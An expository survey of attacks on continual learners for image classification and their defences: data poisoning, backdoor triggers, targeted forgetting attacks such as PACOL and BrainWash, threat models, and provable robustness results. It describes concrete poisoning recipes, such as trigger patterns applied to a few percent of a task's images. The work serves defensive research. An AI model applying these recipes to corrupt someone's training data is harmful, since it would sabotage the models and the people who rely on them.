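# Adversary-aware continual learning: designing incremental learners that withstand malicious training data

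## Continual learning and how malicious data enters it

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of datasets so that it learns from each new dataset and keeps what it learned from earlier ones. A continual learner, also called an incremental learner, trains only on the data that has just arrived. Engineers usually train a neural network once, on all the data shuffled together. When new data arrives, they tend to retrain the whole network from scratch, a resource-intensive practice that *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes as common in industry.

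Data for continual learning often comes from people the model's owner does not control. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who trains on a stream of data from several providers, one of them hostile. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe institutions that cannot share private data, so they pass the model around and each trains it on its own records. In both cases, a single dishonest party can carry out data poisoning, which means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Adversary-aware continual learning, a name Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar gave to a 2023 proposal, means designing the learner on the assumption that some incoming data is hostile.

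### Ten tasks from one dataset

CIFAR-100 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) splits it into ten tasks of ten classes. The learner trains on the tasks in sequence and loses access to each task's 5,000 training images after learning from them.

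The settings differ in what the model is given and what it must predict at test time. Suppose that task 1 includes bears and bicycles, and task 2 includes wolves and tractors. In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with its task number, so the model chooses among that task's ten classes and never has to distinguish a bear from a wolf. In class-incremental learning, there is no task number, and the model must choose among all 100 classes. Domain-incremental learning also withholds the task number, but the possible answers are the same in every task. This fits CIFAR-100 awkwardly, because the model predicts only a class's position within its task, from one to ten, and a bear and a wolf may share a position. Recognising the same objects indoors and later outdoors is a more natural example. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of images, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of task numbers and $\mathcal{Y}$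 the set of labels within a task. The learner must find a function $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$ in the task-incremental setting, $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ in the domain-incremental setting and $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$ in the class-incremental setting.

A network trained on the ten tasks in turn, with no special measures, suffers catastrophic forgetting: training on later tasks destroys its accuracy on earlier ones. Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current task alone. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed that these many small changes do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, contrary to a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The same network can learn all the tasks when their images arrive mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause. In the class-incremental setting, van de Ven and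 colleagues measured 49.8% accuracy for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once and 7.7% for the same network trained task by task. The last task supplies a tenth of the test images, so a network that recognised most of the final ten classes and nothing else would score about 7.7%.

Most measures that increase a model's stability, its ability to keep old knowledge, reduce its plasticity, its ability to acquire new knowledge, and vice versa. A model with frozen weights forgets nothing, but it also can't learn from new data. This makes it immune to poisoned data, so the trade-off matters as much for security as for accuracy.

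### How learners keep old knowledge

Replay is the most widely used approach. The learner stores some images from earlier tasks in a memory buffer, or trains a second network to generate imitations of them, and mixes these with the images of the current task. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the new and replayed images. Replay requires storage and computing time, and some owners may not keep old data at all, for privacy reasons. Poisoned images that enter the buffer are replayed in every later task. Generated images are no safer. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of a handwritten-digit sequence with a small pattern, the generator also drew the pattern onto digits from a later task.

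Dynamic expansion avoids overwriting by adding a new module, called an expert, for each task and freezing the earlier ones. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained network, kept frozen, to turn each image into a list of features. Each expert consists of a small transformation of those features and a linear classifier. At test time the system compares the image's features with stored class prototypes and sends the image to the expert whose prototypes are nearest. The model grows with every task, and choosing the wrong expert usually gives a wrong answer. Freezing also preserves any malicious association an expert has learned, so later training cannot remove it.

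Regularisation-based learners need neither stored images nor new modules. They add a penalty to the loss for moving the weights, or the outputs, away from those of the previous model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the penalty on weights in a general form:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\;\Big[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big]$$

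Here $L_t(w)$ is the loss of a model with weights $w$, averaged over the training examples of task $t$, and $w_{t-1}$ are the weights after the previous task. The second term is half the squared distance from the old weights, weighted by the matrix $H_t$. Large entries in $H_t$ heavily penalize changes to the corresponding weights.

A model with a single weight shows how the penalty affects poisoning. Let the old value be 0 and the loss on the new task be $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. With $H=3$, the update moves the weight to 0.25, a quarter of the way. If an attacker alters the data so that the loss is lowest at 9, the weight moves to 2.25 instead of the 9 it would reach without the penalty. But 2.25 then becomes the anchor for the next task. A clean task with its minimum at 1 brings the weight back only to 1.94, because the penalty blocks three quarters of the correction,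 just as it blocked three quarters of the attack.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one choice of $H$. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, liken the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer for the weights on which earlier tasks depend. They tried equal springs first, that is, $H$ proportional to the identity matrix, on a sequence of scrambled-digit tasks. The old task survived fairly well, but the network could not learn the new one properly. EWC therefore sets $H=\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(F)$, where $\lambda$ fixes the overall importance of old tasks and $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information for weight $i$:

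$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{w_{t-1}}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=w_{t-1}}\right)^2\right]$$

It is the average squared sensitivity of the model's predictions to that weight, over old images $x$ and the labels $y$ that the old model would give them. Near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the loss. If the old images contained poison, $F$ may be large for the weights that encode it, and EWC will then resist changes to those weights. Lin and colleagues call this the characteristic risk of regularisation.

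EWC remains a standard baseline, but its performance depends on how $F$ is computed and how $\lambda$ is tuned. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of computing $F$ on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, split into five tasks in the task-incremental setting. Accuracy was 84.9% with the exact method, 83.4% with the shortcut used in popular software libraries, and 69.5% with no protection against forgetting. On an easier digit benchmark, the best $\lambda$ was orders of magnitude larger for the shortcut than for the exact method. If a defence paper copies $\lambda$ from elsewhere, its method may therefore be beating a badly tuned EWC.

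Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changed outputs and leaves the weights free to move. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, start by running the old model on the images of the new task and recording its probabilities for the old classes. In the running example, the model trained on task 1 looks at wolves and tractors and gives each a probability of being a bear, a bicycle and so on. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on the new labels plus $\lambda_o$ times

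$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i y'_i\log\hat{y}'_i,\qquad y'_i=\frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

where $y$ are the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}$ the current ones, which undergo the same adjustment. The temperature $T$, which Li and Hoiem set to 2, gives small probabilities more say: 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The method needs no old images, but it checks the old behaviour only on the new ones. An attacker who supplies the new images therefore also chooses where LwF looks for forgetting.

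The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues reports the percentage accuracy of these methods on clean data after all ten tasks. The early layers of every network were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, which makes the problem easier than learning from scratch.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
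| LwF | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| A separate small network per task | 76.8 | – | – |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC nearly matches training on all the data when the task number is available, but fails almost completely when the model must choose among all 100 classes. The likely reason, in their view, is that a penalty on change doesn't make the network compare a bear with a wolf if the two never appear together. This weakness affects how attack results should be read. In the experiments of Pawlak and colleagues, EWC ended a class-incremental run on CIFAR-10 at 18.2% accuracy without any poison, so an attack could not reduce its accuracy much further.

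### Four kinds of attack

Attackers use indiscriminate poisoning to lower a model's overall accuracy. Pawlak and colleagues do this with ordinary image corruptions, such as applying the same Gaussian blur to every training image in a task. The labels stay correct, so a person checking them would find no mistake.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make errors on certain inputs and behave normally on others. For example, the attacker may want it to classify one particular photograph of a wolf as a tractor. In continual learning, an attacker can also target an entire earlier task by altering the current task's images so that training on them makes the model forget the earlier one.

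A backdoor is a learned link between a hidden pattern, the trigger, and an output the attacker chooses. Zhong and colleagues took 5% of a task's training images, put a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner of each, and relabeled them as the task's first class. In the running example, this would be 250 of 5,000 images. The model classifies ordinary photographs as before, but the attacker can later make it misclassify a test image by adding the checkerboard.

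An attacker creates test-time adversarial examples after training, without poisoning the training data. For example, the attacker might compute a faint change to the pixels of a bicycle photograph that makes the model classify it as a tractor. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, is a pattern fixed before training, and it works because the model has learned it. Cleaning the training data can remove a backdoor, but it does not stop an attacker from computing adversarial examples.

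### Why defences for one-off training carry over badly

Most standard defences discard outliers, on the assumption that only a small share of the data is poisoned. In the running example, an attacker who controls one task controls 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. One-off training would mix these with the 45,000 clean images, but a continual learner receives them alone. If all 5,000 have the same blur, a filter that compares them with each other will not detect it. Even an attacker who blurs only five of the task's ten classes, or 5% of CIFAR-100, alters half of the data the learner receives for that task.

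The defender no longer has the older images, which might have exposed the blur by comparison. Hu and Duan point out that at each step the defender holds only the current dataset, and so cannot compute the loss over all tasks so far, which is the quantity worth protecting. Even with the older images, a difference would not prove much, because a new task is supposed to look different from the last. Replay learners are better placed, because the clean images in their buffer make the situation resemble one-off training. Pawlak and colleagues concede that this weakens their attack, but they call the guarantee of a clean buffer unrealistic, since it holds only because their attacker poisons a single task.

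Developers usually catch bad training runs with a validation set, a portion of the data held back for checking. In this setting, the validation set comes from the same delivery as the training data. If the delivered images are blurred, the validation images are blurred too, so a network trained on blurred wolves still scores well. Even a low score would not prove that the data was bad, because nobody knows beforehand what accuracy an unfamiliar task should reach.

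Methods that inspect or repair the finished model depend less on the shape of the data. In 2025, Pawlak and colleagues thought some of these methods could be adapted to continual learning, but knew of no evaluation in that setting. Lin and colleagues note that a repair strong enough to remove a backdoor can also disturb benign knowledge, and that the images needed to restore that knowledge are no longer available.

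### Clean accuracy, forgetting and attack success rate

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, supply the usual formulas for accuracy and forgetting. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Clean accuracy is the average over all tasks learned, on unaltered test data:

$$A_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{k,j}$$

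Forgetting compares the best accuracy the model ever had on an earlier task with its accuracy now, and averages over the earlier tasks:

$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(\max_{j\le l<k}a_{l,j}-a_{k,j}\right)$$

(This $F_k$ has nothing to do with the Fisher information.) Attack success rate applies to backdoors that aim at a particular class. Take the set $S$ of test images that do not belong to the attacker's class $y^*$, add the trigger to each, written $M(x)$, and count how many the model $f_w$ assigns to $y^*$:

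$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[f_w(M(x))=y^*\right]$$

Some papers, including the one by Zhong and colleagues, report accuracy on triggered images instead. The two figures are not interchangeable, because when the model assigns a triggered image to a class that is neither the true class nor the attacker's target, the result counts as an error but not as a successful attack.

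Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for a learner that trains on three tasks, once on clean data and once with an indiscriminate attack on task 2.

| After training on | Task 1, clean run | Task 2, clean run | Task 3, clean run | Task 1, attacked run | Task 2, attacked run | Task 3, attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 78 | – | 55 | 40 | – |
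| Task 3 | 60 | 72 | 75 | 45 | 36 | 75 |

Clean accuracy is (60 + 72 + 75)/3 = 69% in the clean run and (45 + 36 + 75)/3 = 52% in the attacked run. Average forgetting is 13 points in the clean run (the mean of 80 − 60 and 78 − 72) and 19.5 points in the attacked run (the mean of 80 − 45 and 40 − 36). The attack lowers final accuracy most on task 2, yet forgetting on that task drops from 6 points to 4 because the model never learned it properly. Chaudhry and colleagues capture this failure to learn with a further measure, intransigence, which subtracts $a_{k,k}$ from the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far. If the reference model reaches 80% on task 2, intransigence on that task is 2 points in the clean run and 40 in the attacked run.

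A backdoor could leave every metric from the clean run unchanged. Three CIFAR-100 tasks have 3,000 test images, and 2,900 of them are outside the attacker's target class. If the model classifies 2,610 of those 2,900 as the target class when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 90%, while clean accuracy is still 69%.

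## Choosing which attacker to design against

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. The designer of a continual learner needs one before choosing a defence, because no defence stops every attacker. Published attacks show which assumptions are plausible, although researchers have run most of these attacks on small image datasets.

### Questions about the attacker

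Every new delivery of data gives an attacker another chance. If an attacker has an independent probability $p$ of poisoning each of $n$ tasks, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. Zhong and colleagues calculate that with ten tasks and a 30% chance on each, this probability is 97%. Even a 5% chance on each gives 40%. The formula does not apply when all the batches come from one dishonest supplier, because the attacks are then not independent. An attacker can also target a class from an earlier task. If the model learned to recognize bears in task 1, an attacker who wants it to misclassify them can hide the poison among the wolves and tractors of task 2, where nobody is looking for an attack on bears.

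The designer must also estimate what share of a task the attacker can alter. A contributor who poisons 1% of a 5,000-image CIFAR-100 task changes 50 images, which the clean majority may help to expose. A provider who delivers the whole task can change every image.

Whether the attacker can change labels depends on who does the labelling. An attacker who supplies labelled photographs can label a photograph of a wolf as a tractor. If the model's owner labels the photographs, the attacker can change only the pixels and can't use the attacks that do the most damage per image.

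Attackers differ in what they know about the model. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, from a grey-box attacker, who knows only its architecture, and a black-box attacker, who knows neither. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, consider it rather unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the weights. But that assumption is realistic for the institutions that Zhong and colleagues describe, since each holds the weights while it trains. An attacker who knows nothing about the model may still have old training data, such as images from task 1, perhaps because they come from a public dataset.

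The attacker's aim determines what the owner must measure. General damage lowers average accuracy. Erasing one old task shows most clearly in the accuracy on test images from that task, but the owner may not have kept any. A backdoor doesn't show up in either average accuracy or accuracy on the old task.

Attackers can target more than the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Alfous and Kuniyilh, 2026) considers networks of sensors and other small devices that learn continually. An attacker there might tamper with the sensors, the replay images stored on a nearby device, or the pretraining data. Ordinary access controls can protect the stored images. Poisoned pretraining data is harder to defend against, especially for Lin and colleagues' dynamic-expansion learner, because its experts all share one pretrained network.

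### Why a learner that remembers also remembers poison

Umer and colleagues attribute EWC's weakness to the fact that the penalty meant to preserve learned associations protects false ones along with true ones. The single-weight model with $H=3$ shows how long a false association can last. Suppose poisoning has pushed the weight to 4, and each later clean task has its lowest loss at 0. Each update keeps three quarters of the old value, so the weight is still 0.95 after five clean tasks. If the poison has also raised $H$ to 9, as it can under EWC, the weight is still 2.36. A backdoor can last even longer because clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them may barely change the weights that respond to it.

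LwF can carry a backdoor from the old model into the updated one because it uses the old model's outputs as training targets. If an attacker puts the backdoor's trigger on some of the new images, the old model assigns those images to the attacker's class, and training preserves that prediction.

Deep generative replay (DGR), the form of replay that uses generated images, can manufacture fresh poison. When the generator draws the trigger, the learner labels the image with the previous version of the classifier, which has already learned the backdoor and so supplies the attacker's class. Yet replay also shields knowledge that the model gained before the attack. At task $T$, DGR minimises

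$$L=\frac{1}{T}\,L_{\text{new}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)L_{\text{replayed}}$$

where the two terms are the average losses on new and replayed images. In the tenth task the replayed images carry 90% of the weight. If the attacker poisons 5% of that task, the poison has about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 5% if the attacker had struck in the first task.

Learners that give each task its own part of the network, called an expert, retain the effects of poisoned data just as reliably, but they can confine those effects to one expert. For example, a backdoor in the expert for wolves and tractors does not alter the expert for bears and bicycles. This protection depends on keeping the experts separate and sending each image to the right one.

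Alfous and Kuniyilh expect contrastive learners to be more vulnerable than any of these. A contrastive learner trains a representation that places similar inputs close together. If poisoned images move inputs containing the trigger towards the attacker's class, each replay repeats the effect, and later tasks build on the distorted representation. The argument is plausible, but their comparison does not base its ratings on measured success rates. It rates persistence as "moderate" for ordinary continual learning and "high" for contrastive continual learning.

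### Backdoors planted with 1% of the data

Umer and colleagues tested EWC on five tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. They left task 1 clean, put a small grey square on 1% of the images in later tasks, and labelled those images as zeros. With no square on the test images, average accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 97.1% without an attack. They then added the square to half of the test images from task 1. Accuracy on that task fell from 97.8% to 68.6% if they had poisoned tasks 2 to 5, and to 91.4% if they had poisoned only task 5.

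Mixing marked and unmarked test images makes the strength of the attack hard to see. Accuracy on the unmarked images stayed near 98%, so the model must have classified about 39% of the marked ones correctly in the first case and 85% in the second. One poisoned task therefore had a fairly small effect. The attack did better when each task was to tell two digits apart. The implied accuracy on marked images was then about 54%, close to guessing, whether the attacker had poisoned four tasks or one. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with one poisoned task (75.1% against 76.1%) because that model did a little worse on the unmarked images, though Umer and colleagues took the difference to mean that the attack on one task was slightly more severe.

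They describe the result as forgetting, or a false memory. The models had forgotten almost nothing by the usual formula, since they still recognised unmarked digits from task 1. The experiment demonstrates a backdoor that affects a task the attacker never touched.

Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, replaced the square with a frame too faint for a person to see. They attacked two forms of EWC, two forms of DGR, and synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates the importance of each weight during training. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisoned only the last of five tasks and added two harder datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Both papers report attacks with 1% poison in each affected task. At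 test time, Umer and Polikar added the frame to every task 1 image that did not already belong to the attacker's class. The table gives percentage accuracy on task 1 in the domain-incremental setting.

| Learner and dataset | No attack | Tasks 2–5 poisoned | Task 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 88 | 10 | 10 |
| SI, rotated digits | 88 | 11 | 14 |
| DGR, rotated digits | 95 | 12 | 11 |
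| DGR, SVHN | 63 | – | 14 |
| DGR, CIFAR-10 | 81 | – | 40 |

On the rotated digits, an accuracy of about 10% means the attack succeeded completely, because only the unmarked zeros are still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99%. The accuracy figure looks milder because each task has only two classes, and the images of one class carry no frame. Accuracy on the other four CIFAR-10 tasks changed by no more than three points.

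Poisoning only task 5 was far more effective here than in the 2020 test on shuffled digits. The trigger and the setting differ between the experiments, but the similarity of the tasks probably matters too. The attack on EWC and SI relies on related tasks, and a rotated 3 looks more like the original than a shuffled one does. The evidence against these two learners comes only from digits. Umer and Polikar left them out of the harder tests because both learners perform badly there even without an attack.

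Replay made the attacker's job somewhat harder. DGR keeps showing the model clean images of task 1, so the attacker needs some genuine task 1 images, adds the frame and a false label to them, and inserts them into a later task. Umer and Polikar call replay a built-in defence against an attacker who does not know about it. They give no accuracy figures for such an attacker, so other evidence is needed to tell how much replay protects the model.

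### Eleven learners, and the order of the tasks

Zhong and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the current task. They tested four regularisation-based learners, six that use replay, and one called XdG, which gives each task a random subset of the network's units. The learners trained on ten tasks of shuffled digits in sequence, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data for either the first or the last task. On the poisoned task, accuracy on images with the trigger fell almost to zero for every learner tested in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings.

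The effect on other tasks depended on which task the attacker poisoned. Poisoning task 1 reduced DGR's accuracy on images with the trigger almost to zero in all the later tasks too, while poisoning task 10 reduced it by only about 30% in the earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learns first. A model that learns the trigger early continues to rely on it as new tasks arrive, whereas knowledge of the digits competes with the trigger if the model learns them first. The small weight that DGR gives to a late task probably also contributes.

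The owner should therefore check the first deliveries most closely, because poison in them can affect more of the later tasks. When several institutions pass the model around repeatedly, however, no task can safely be treated as last, because the institution that trains last in one round is followed by the others in the next.

Only XdG resisted the backdoor's spread to other tasks. It requires the task number at test time, and its sub-networks overlap relatively little. Knowing the task number was not enough by itself. The backdoor still spread in the other learners tested in that setting, which had separate output layers for each task but shared the rest of the network.

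On the digits, poisoning just 0.1% of task 1 reduced EWC's average accuracy on images with the trigger to 14.5% across all ten tasks, about 80 points below its accuracy without an attack. Poisoning 1% of tasks 2, 5 and 8 did at least as much damage as poisoning 5% of a single task, and it still worked when each task contained only a fragment of the trigger. A check with a separate limit on suspicious images for each task could miss an attack spread across tasks.

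The attacks were weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect that learners that forget most of what they know about these images also forget the backdoor, and they expect better learners to be more vulnerable. Umer and Polikar's high success rates on CIFAR-10 do not contradict this, because they poisoned the last task and the model had no later training in which to forget the backdoor. Still, it would be wrong to apply the 0.1% figure for digits to photographs.

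### Erasing an old task without a trigger

Liu and Ditzler tried to lower accuracy on ordinary images of task 1 by poisoning tasks 4 and 5. They compared two attackers. The first inserts old images from task 1 with false labels. The second, called PACOL, makes faint changes to the current task's images and leaves the labels correct. These changes move the weights in roughly the same direction as falsely labelled old images would. The table shows DGR's accuracy on task 1, in per cent, with 1% of tasks 4 and 5 poisoned.

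| Dataset | No attack | False labels | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3 | 49.6 | 87.3 | 89.4 |
| Pairs of digits | 87.1 | 22.9 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 77.3 |

False labels did much more damage than PACOL on the first three datasets. On CIFAR-10, neither had much effect at 1%, though false labels lowered accuracy to 71.9% at 3%. Access to the model mattered less than the type of attack. Liu and Ditzler conclude that the white-box attack is the strongest form of PACOL, but the black-box version did more harm on SVHN, and the gaps elsewhere are small. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have protected this learner very little. The black-box attacker does need some images from task 1 to train a substitute model.

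Replay of old images did not stop the attacker who used false labels. With 1% poison, that attacker lowered DGR's score on the rotated digits by 44 points and EWC's by only about 2. The comparison makes EWC look better than it is, because EWC scored just 63.2% on task 1 without an attack, far below the 88% that Umer and Polikar obtained on a similarly built dataset.

Correct labels make up for some of PACOL's weakness, because they make the poison harder to find. Liu and Ditzler tested a standard filter on a small digit dataset in which 1% of the images were poisoned, letting it discard the 5% of images farthest from their class average. It caught 98.5% of the falsely labelled images but only 7.8% of those made by PACOL, hardly more than the 5% that random discarding would catch. A different filter found 57.7% of the PACOL images on CIFAR-10, so they are not always this hard to detect.

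PACOL requires data from the old task. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, removed that requirement. Their attacker has the model's weights and the next task's data, and reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images from the model itself. An owner who deletes old data for privacy reasons has therefore not put it entirely out of an attacker's reach. The attacker then makes small changes to the new images, again without touching the labels, so as to raise

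$$L_{\text{old}}(\tilde w)-\eta\,L_{\text{new}}(\tilde w)$$

where $\tilde w$ are the weights after training on the poisoned task, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on the substitutes and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on clean images of the new task. A "reckless" attacker sets $\eta$ to zero and does not care whether the model learns the new task. A "cautious" one chooses a positive $\eta$, because the owner may check accuracy on the new task and become suspicious if it is low. Against the cautious attacker, a good score on the latest task is no reassurance. The owner needs test images from earlier tasks, stored where no supplier of data can alter them.

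Abbasi and colleagues report that BrainWash degraded several regularisation-based learners on three datasets. The attacker did not know which method the owner used, and planned the attack as if there were no penalty on changing the weights. The tests used the task-incremental setting, where each task has its own output layer. EWC performs best on clean data in this setting, so the result can't be explained by the learner having already failed before the attack.

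Generative replay can also be attacked. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Siteng Kang, Zhan Shi and Xinhua Zhang presented a poisoning attack on it designed to promote forgetting. If successful, such an attack would compromise the generated images meant to preserve what the model learned from old tasks. *Amnesia* (2026), a later paper on attacking replay, cites their work and emphasizes stealth.

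### Cruder attackers with more data

Most of the attackers studied between 2020 and 2023 control a small part of a task and alter it with some skill. In 2025, Pawlak and colleagues considered a data provider who can blur a whole task without any knowledge of the model. Almost anyone who supplies a batch could do this, even by accident with a faulty camera, which changes a designer's priorities.

Older threats, including backdoors, remain a concern. Lin and colleagues again designed against backdoors in 2026, and researchers have built backdoors specifically to survive training on later tasks. Hu and Duan defined formal classes of attack, which make it possible to prove what a learner can withstand instead of testing it against published attacks one by one.

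### Five attackers to plan for

A designer who buys data from outside should first guard against a provider who supplies one bad batch, because that attacker needs the least skill. If outsiders also supply labels, the next priority is a contributor who supplies a small share of a task's data, because even 1% can do a lot of damage. If partners train the model themselves, the designer should also plan for a white-box attacker. The last row of the table covers an attacker who never touches the training data, whom none of the other four defences is designed to stop.

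| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Likely aim | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of one bad batch | Every image in one task, with no knowledge of the model | General damage | Judge the task as a whole, and roll the model back if the task harms it |
| Contributor to a shared batch | About 1% of a task's images, and their labels | A backdoor, or forgetting of one old task | Find and remove the poisoned samples within the task |
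| Partner who also trains the model | The pixels of one task, with access to the weights | Forgetting of old tasks | Train in a way that limits the harm from poison no filter has found, and test on protected images from old tasks |
| Supplier who returns many times | A small share of many tasks | A backdoor, or gradual damage | Use a learner with a proven tolerance for repeated attacks, and limit how many tasks one supplier provides |
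| User of the finished model | Test images only | Errors on images of the user's choice | Train the model to give stable answers when an input changes slightly |

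## Which attacks a learner can provably survive

Testing a learner against published attacks can't rule out a better attack. A proof can, for the learners and attackers that it covers. Hu and Duan supply such proofs for regularisation-based learners. Hu and Duan call an attack defensible if the learner's excess risk still falls to zero as the number of tasks grows. Excess risk is how much worse the learned model does than the best possible model on the clean data:

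$$\mathcal{R}_T(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar L_t(w)\;-\;\min_{v}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar L_t(v)$$

Here $\bar L_t(w)$ is the expected loss of a model with weights $w$ on clean data from task $t$, and the minimum is over all weights $v$. For linear models they use a simpler measure, the expected squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

A learner left with even a tiny permanent error fails this standard, but a neural network with a backdoor can pass it, because the backdoor need not affect performance on clean data.

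### A game with one round per task

Hu and Duan describe the contest as an online zero-sum game. It is zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and online because both sides must act on each task before they see the next. The defender picks the regularisation matrix $H_t$. The attacker, who knows the current weights and the clean data, then picks a perturbation $\eta_t$ and adds it to the inputs, the labels or both. The learner trains on the result, and its new weights become the anchor for the next round. In symbols, the two sides play

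$$\min_{H_t}\;\max_{\hat\eta_t,\tilde\eta_t}\;\mathcal{R}_t(w_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\eta_t+\tilde\eta_t\|_F^2\big]\le M$$

where $\hat\eta_t$ and $\tilde\eta_t$ are the systematic and random parts of the perturbation. The budget $M$ limits the sum of the squares of all the changes, averaged over the attacker's random choices. A CIFAR-100 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so adding 0.1 to each costs about 31, and doing this to all 5,000 images of a task costs about 154,000. Halving every change cuts the cost to a quarter.

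In the single-weight model, suppose that the clean data of task $t$ point to the value $y_t$. The update is then

$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t),\qquad c_t=\frac{H_t}{1+H_t}$$

The factor $1-c_t$, a quarter in the earlier example, scales both the perturbation and the clean data. When a model has many weights, the attacker can also choose how to change the data, and some changes move the weights much more than others. Hu and Duan show that the best random perturbation puts the whole budget into the direction that raises the loss most. Neither side can compute that loss exactly without the old datasets, so both approximate it from the second derivatives of each task's loss.

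### Frequency, size and shift

Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties. Let $K$ be the number of tasks, out of $T$, that the attacker poisons.

An attack is frequent if $K=\Theta(T)$, meaning that $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, as when a supplier poisons every tenth delivery. An attack is infrequent if $K=O(1)$, meaning that $K$ never exceeds some fixed number, as when a provider delivers three bad batches before the owner cancels the contract. An attacker who poisons about $\sqrt{T}$ tasks fits neither definition, but Hu and Duan can treat this case as infrequent if very large errors are rare in the clean data.

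An attack is unbounded if $M=\Omega(T)$, meaning the budget for each attack, $M$, grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, $T$. It is bounded if $M=o(T)$, meaning $M/T$ shrinks to zero. An attack with a fixed budget of 4 is bounded, and so is one with a budget of $\sqrt{T}$, even though $\sqrt{T}$ grows forever. An attack whose budget equals the number of tasks, such as 100 over 100 tasks and 10,000 over 10,000 tasks, is unbounded. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attack that alters only the pixels in tasks of a fixed size is always bounded. Unbounded attacks require data without these limits, such as unchecked sensor readings.

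An attack is shifted if $\hat\eta_t\neq 0$, where $\hat\eta_t$ is the average perturbation given everything known when the attacker chooses it. The rest of the perturbation, $\tilde\eta_t$, averages zero. For example, adding one degree to every thermometer reading is a shifted attack, but tossing a coin for each reading to choose between adding and subtracting a degree is not. The blur, the checkerboard trigger and the false labels of the previous sections are all shifted attacks, because their changes do not average to zero.

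Hu and Duan reach these results:

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Guaranteed convergence, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Fast convergence, with a robust regulariser |

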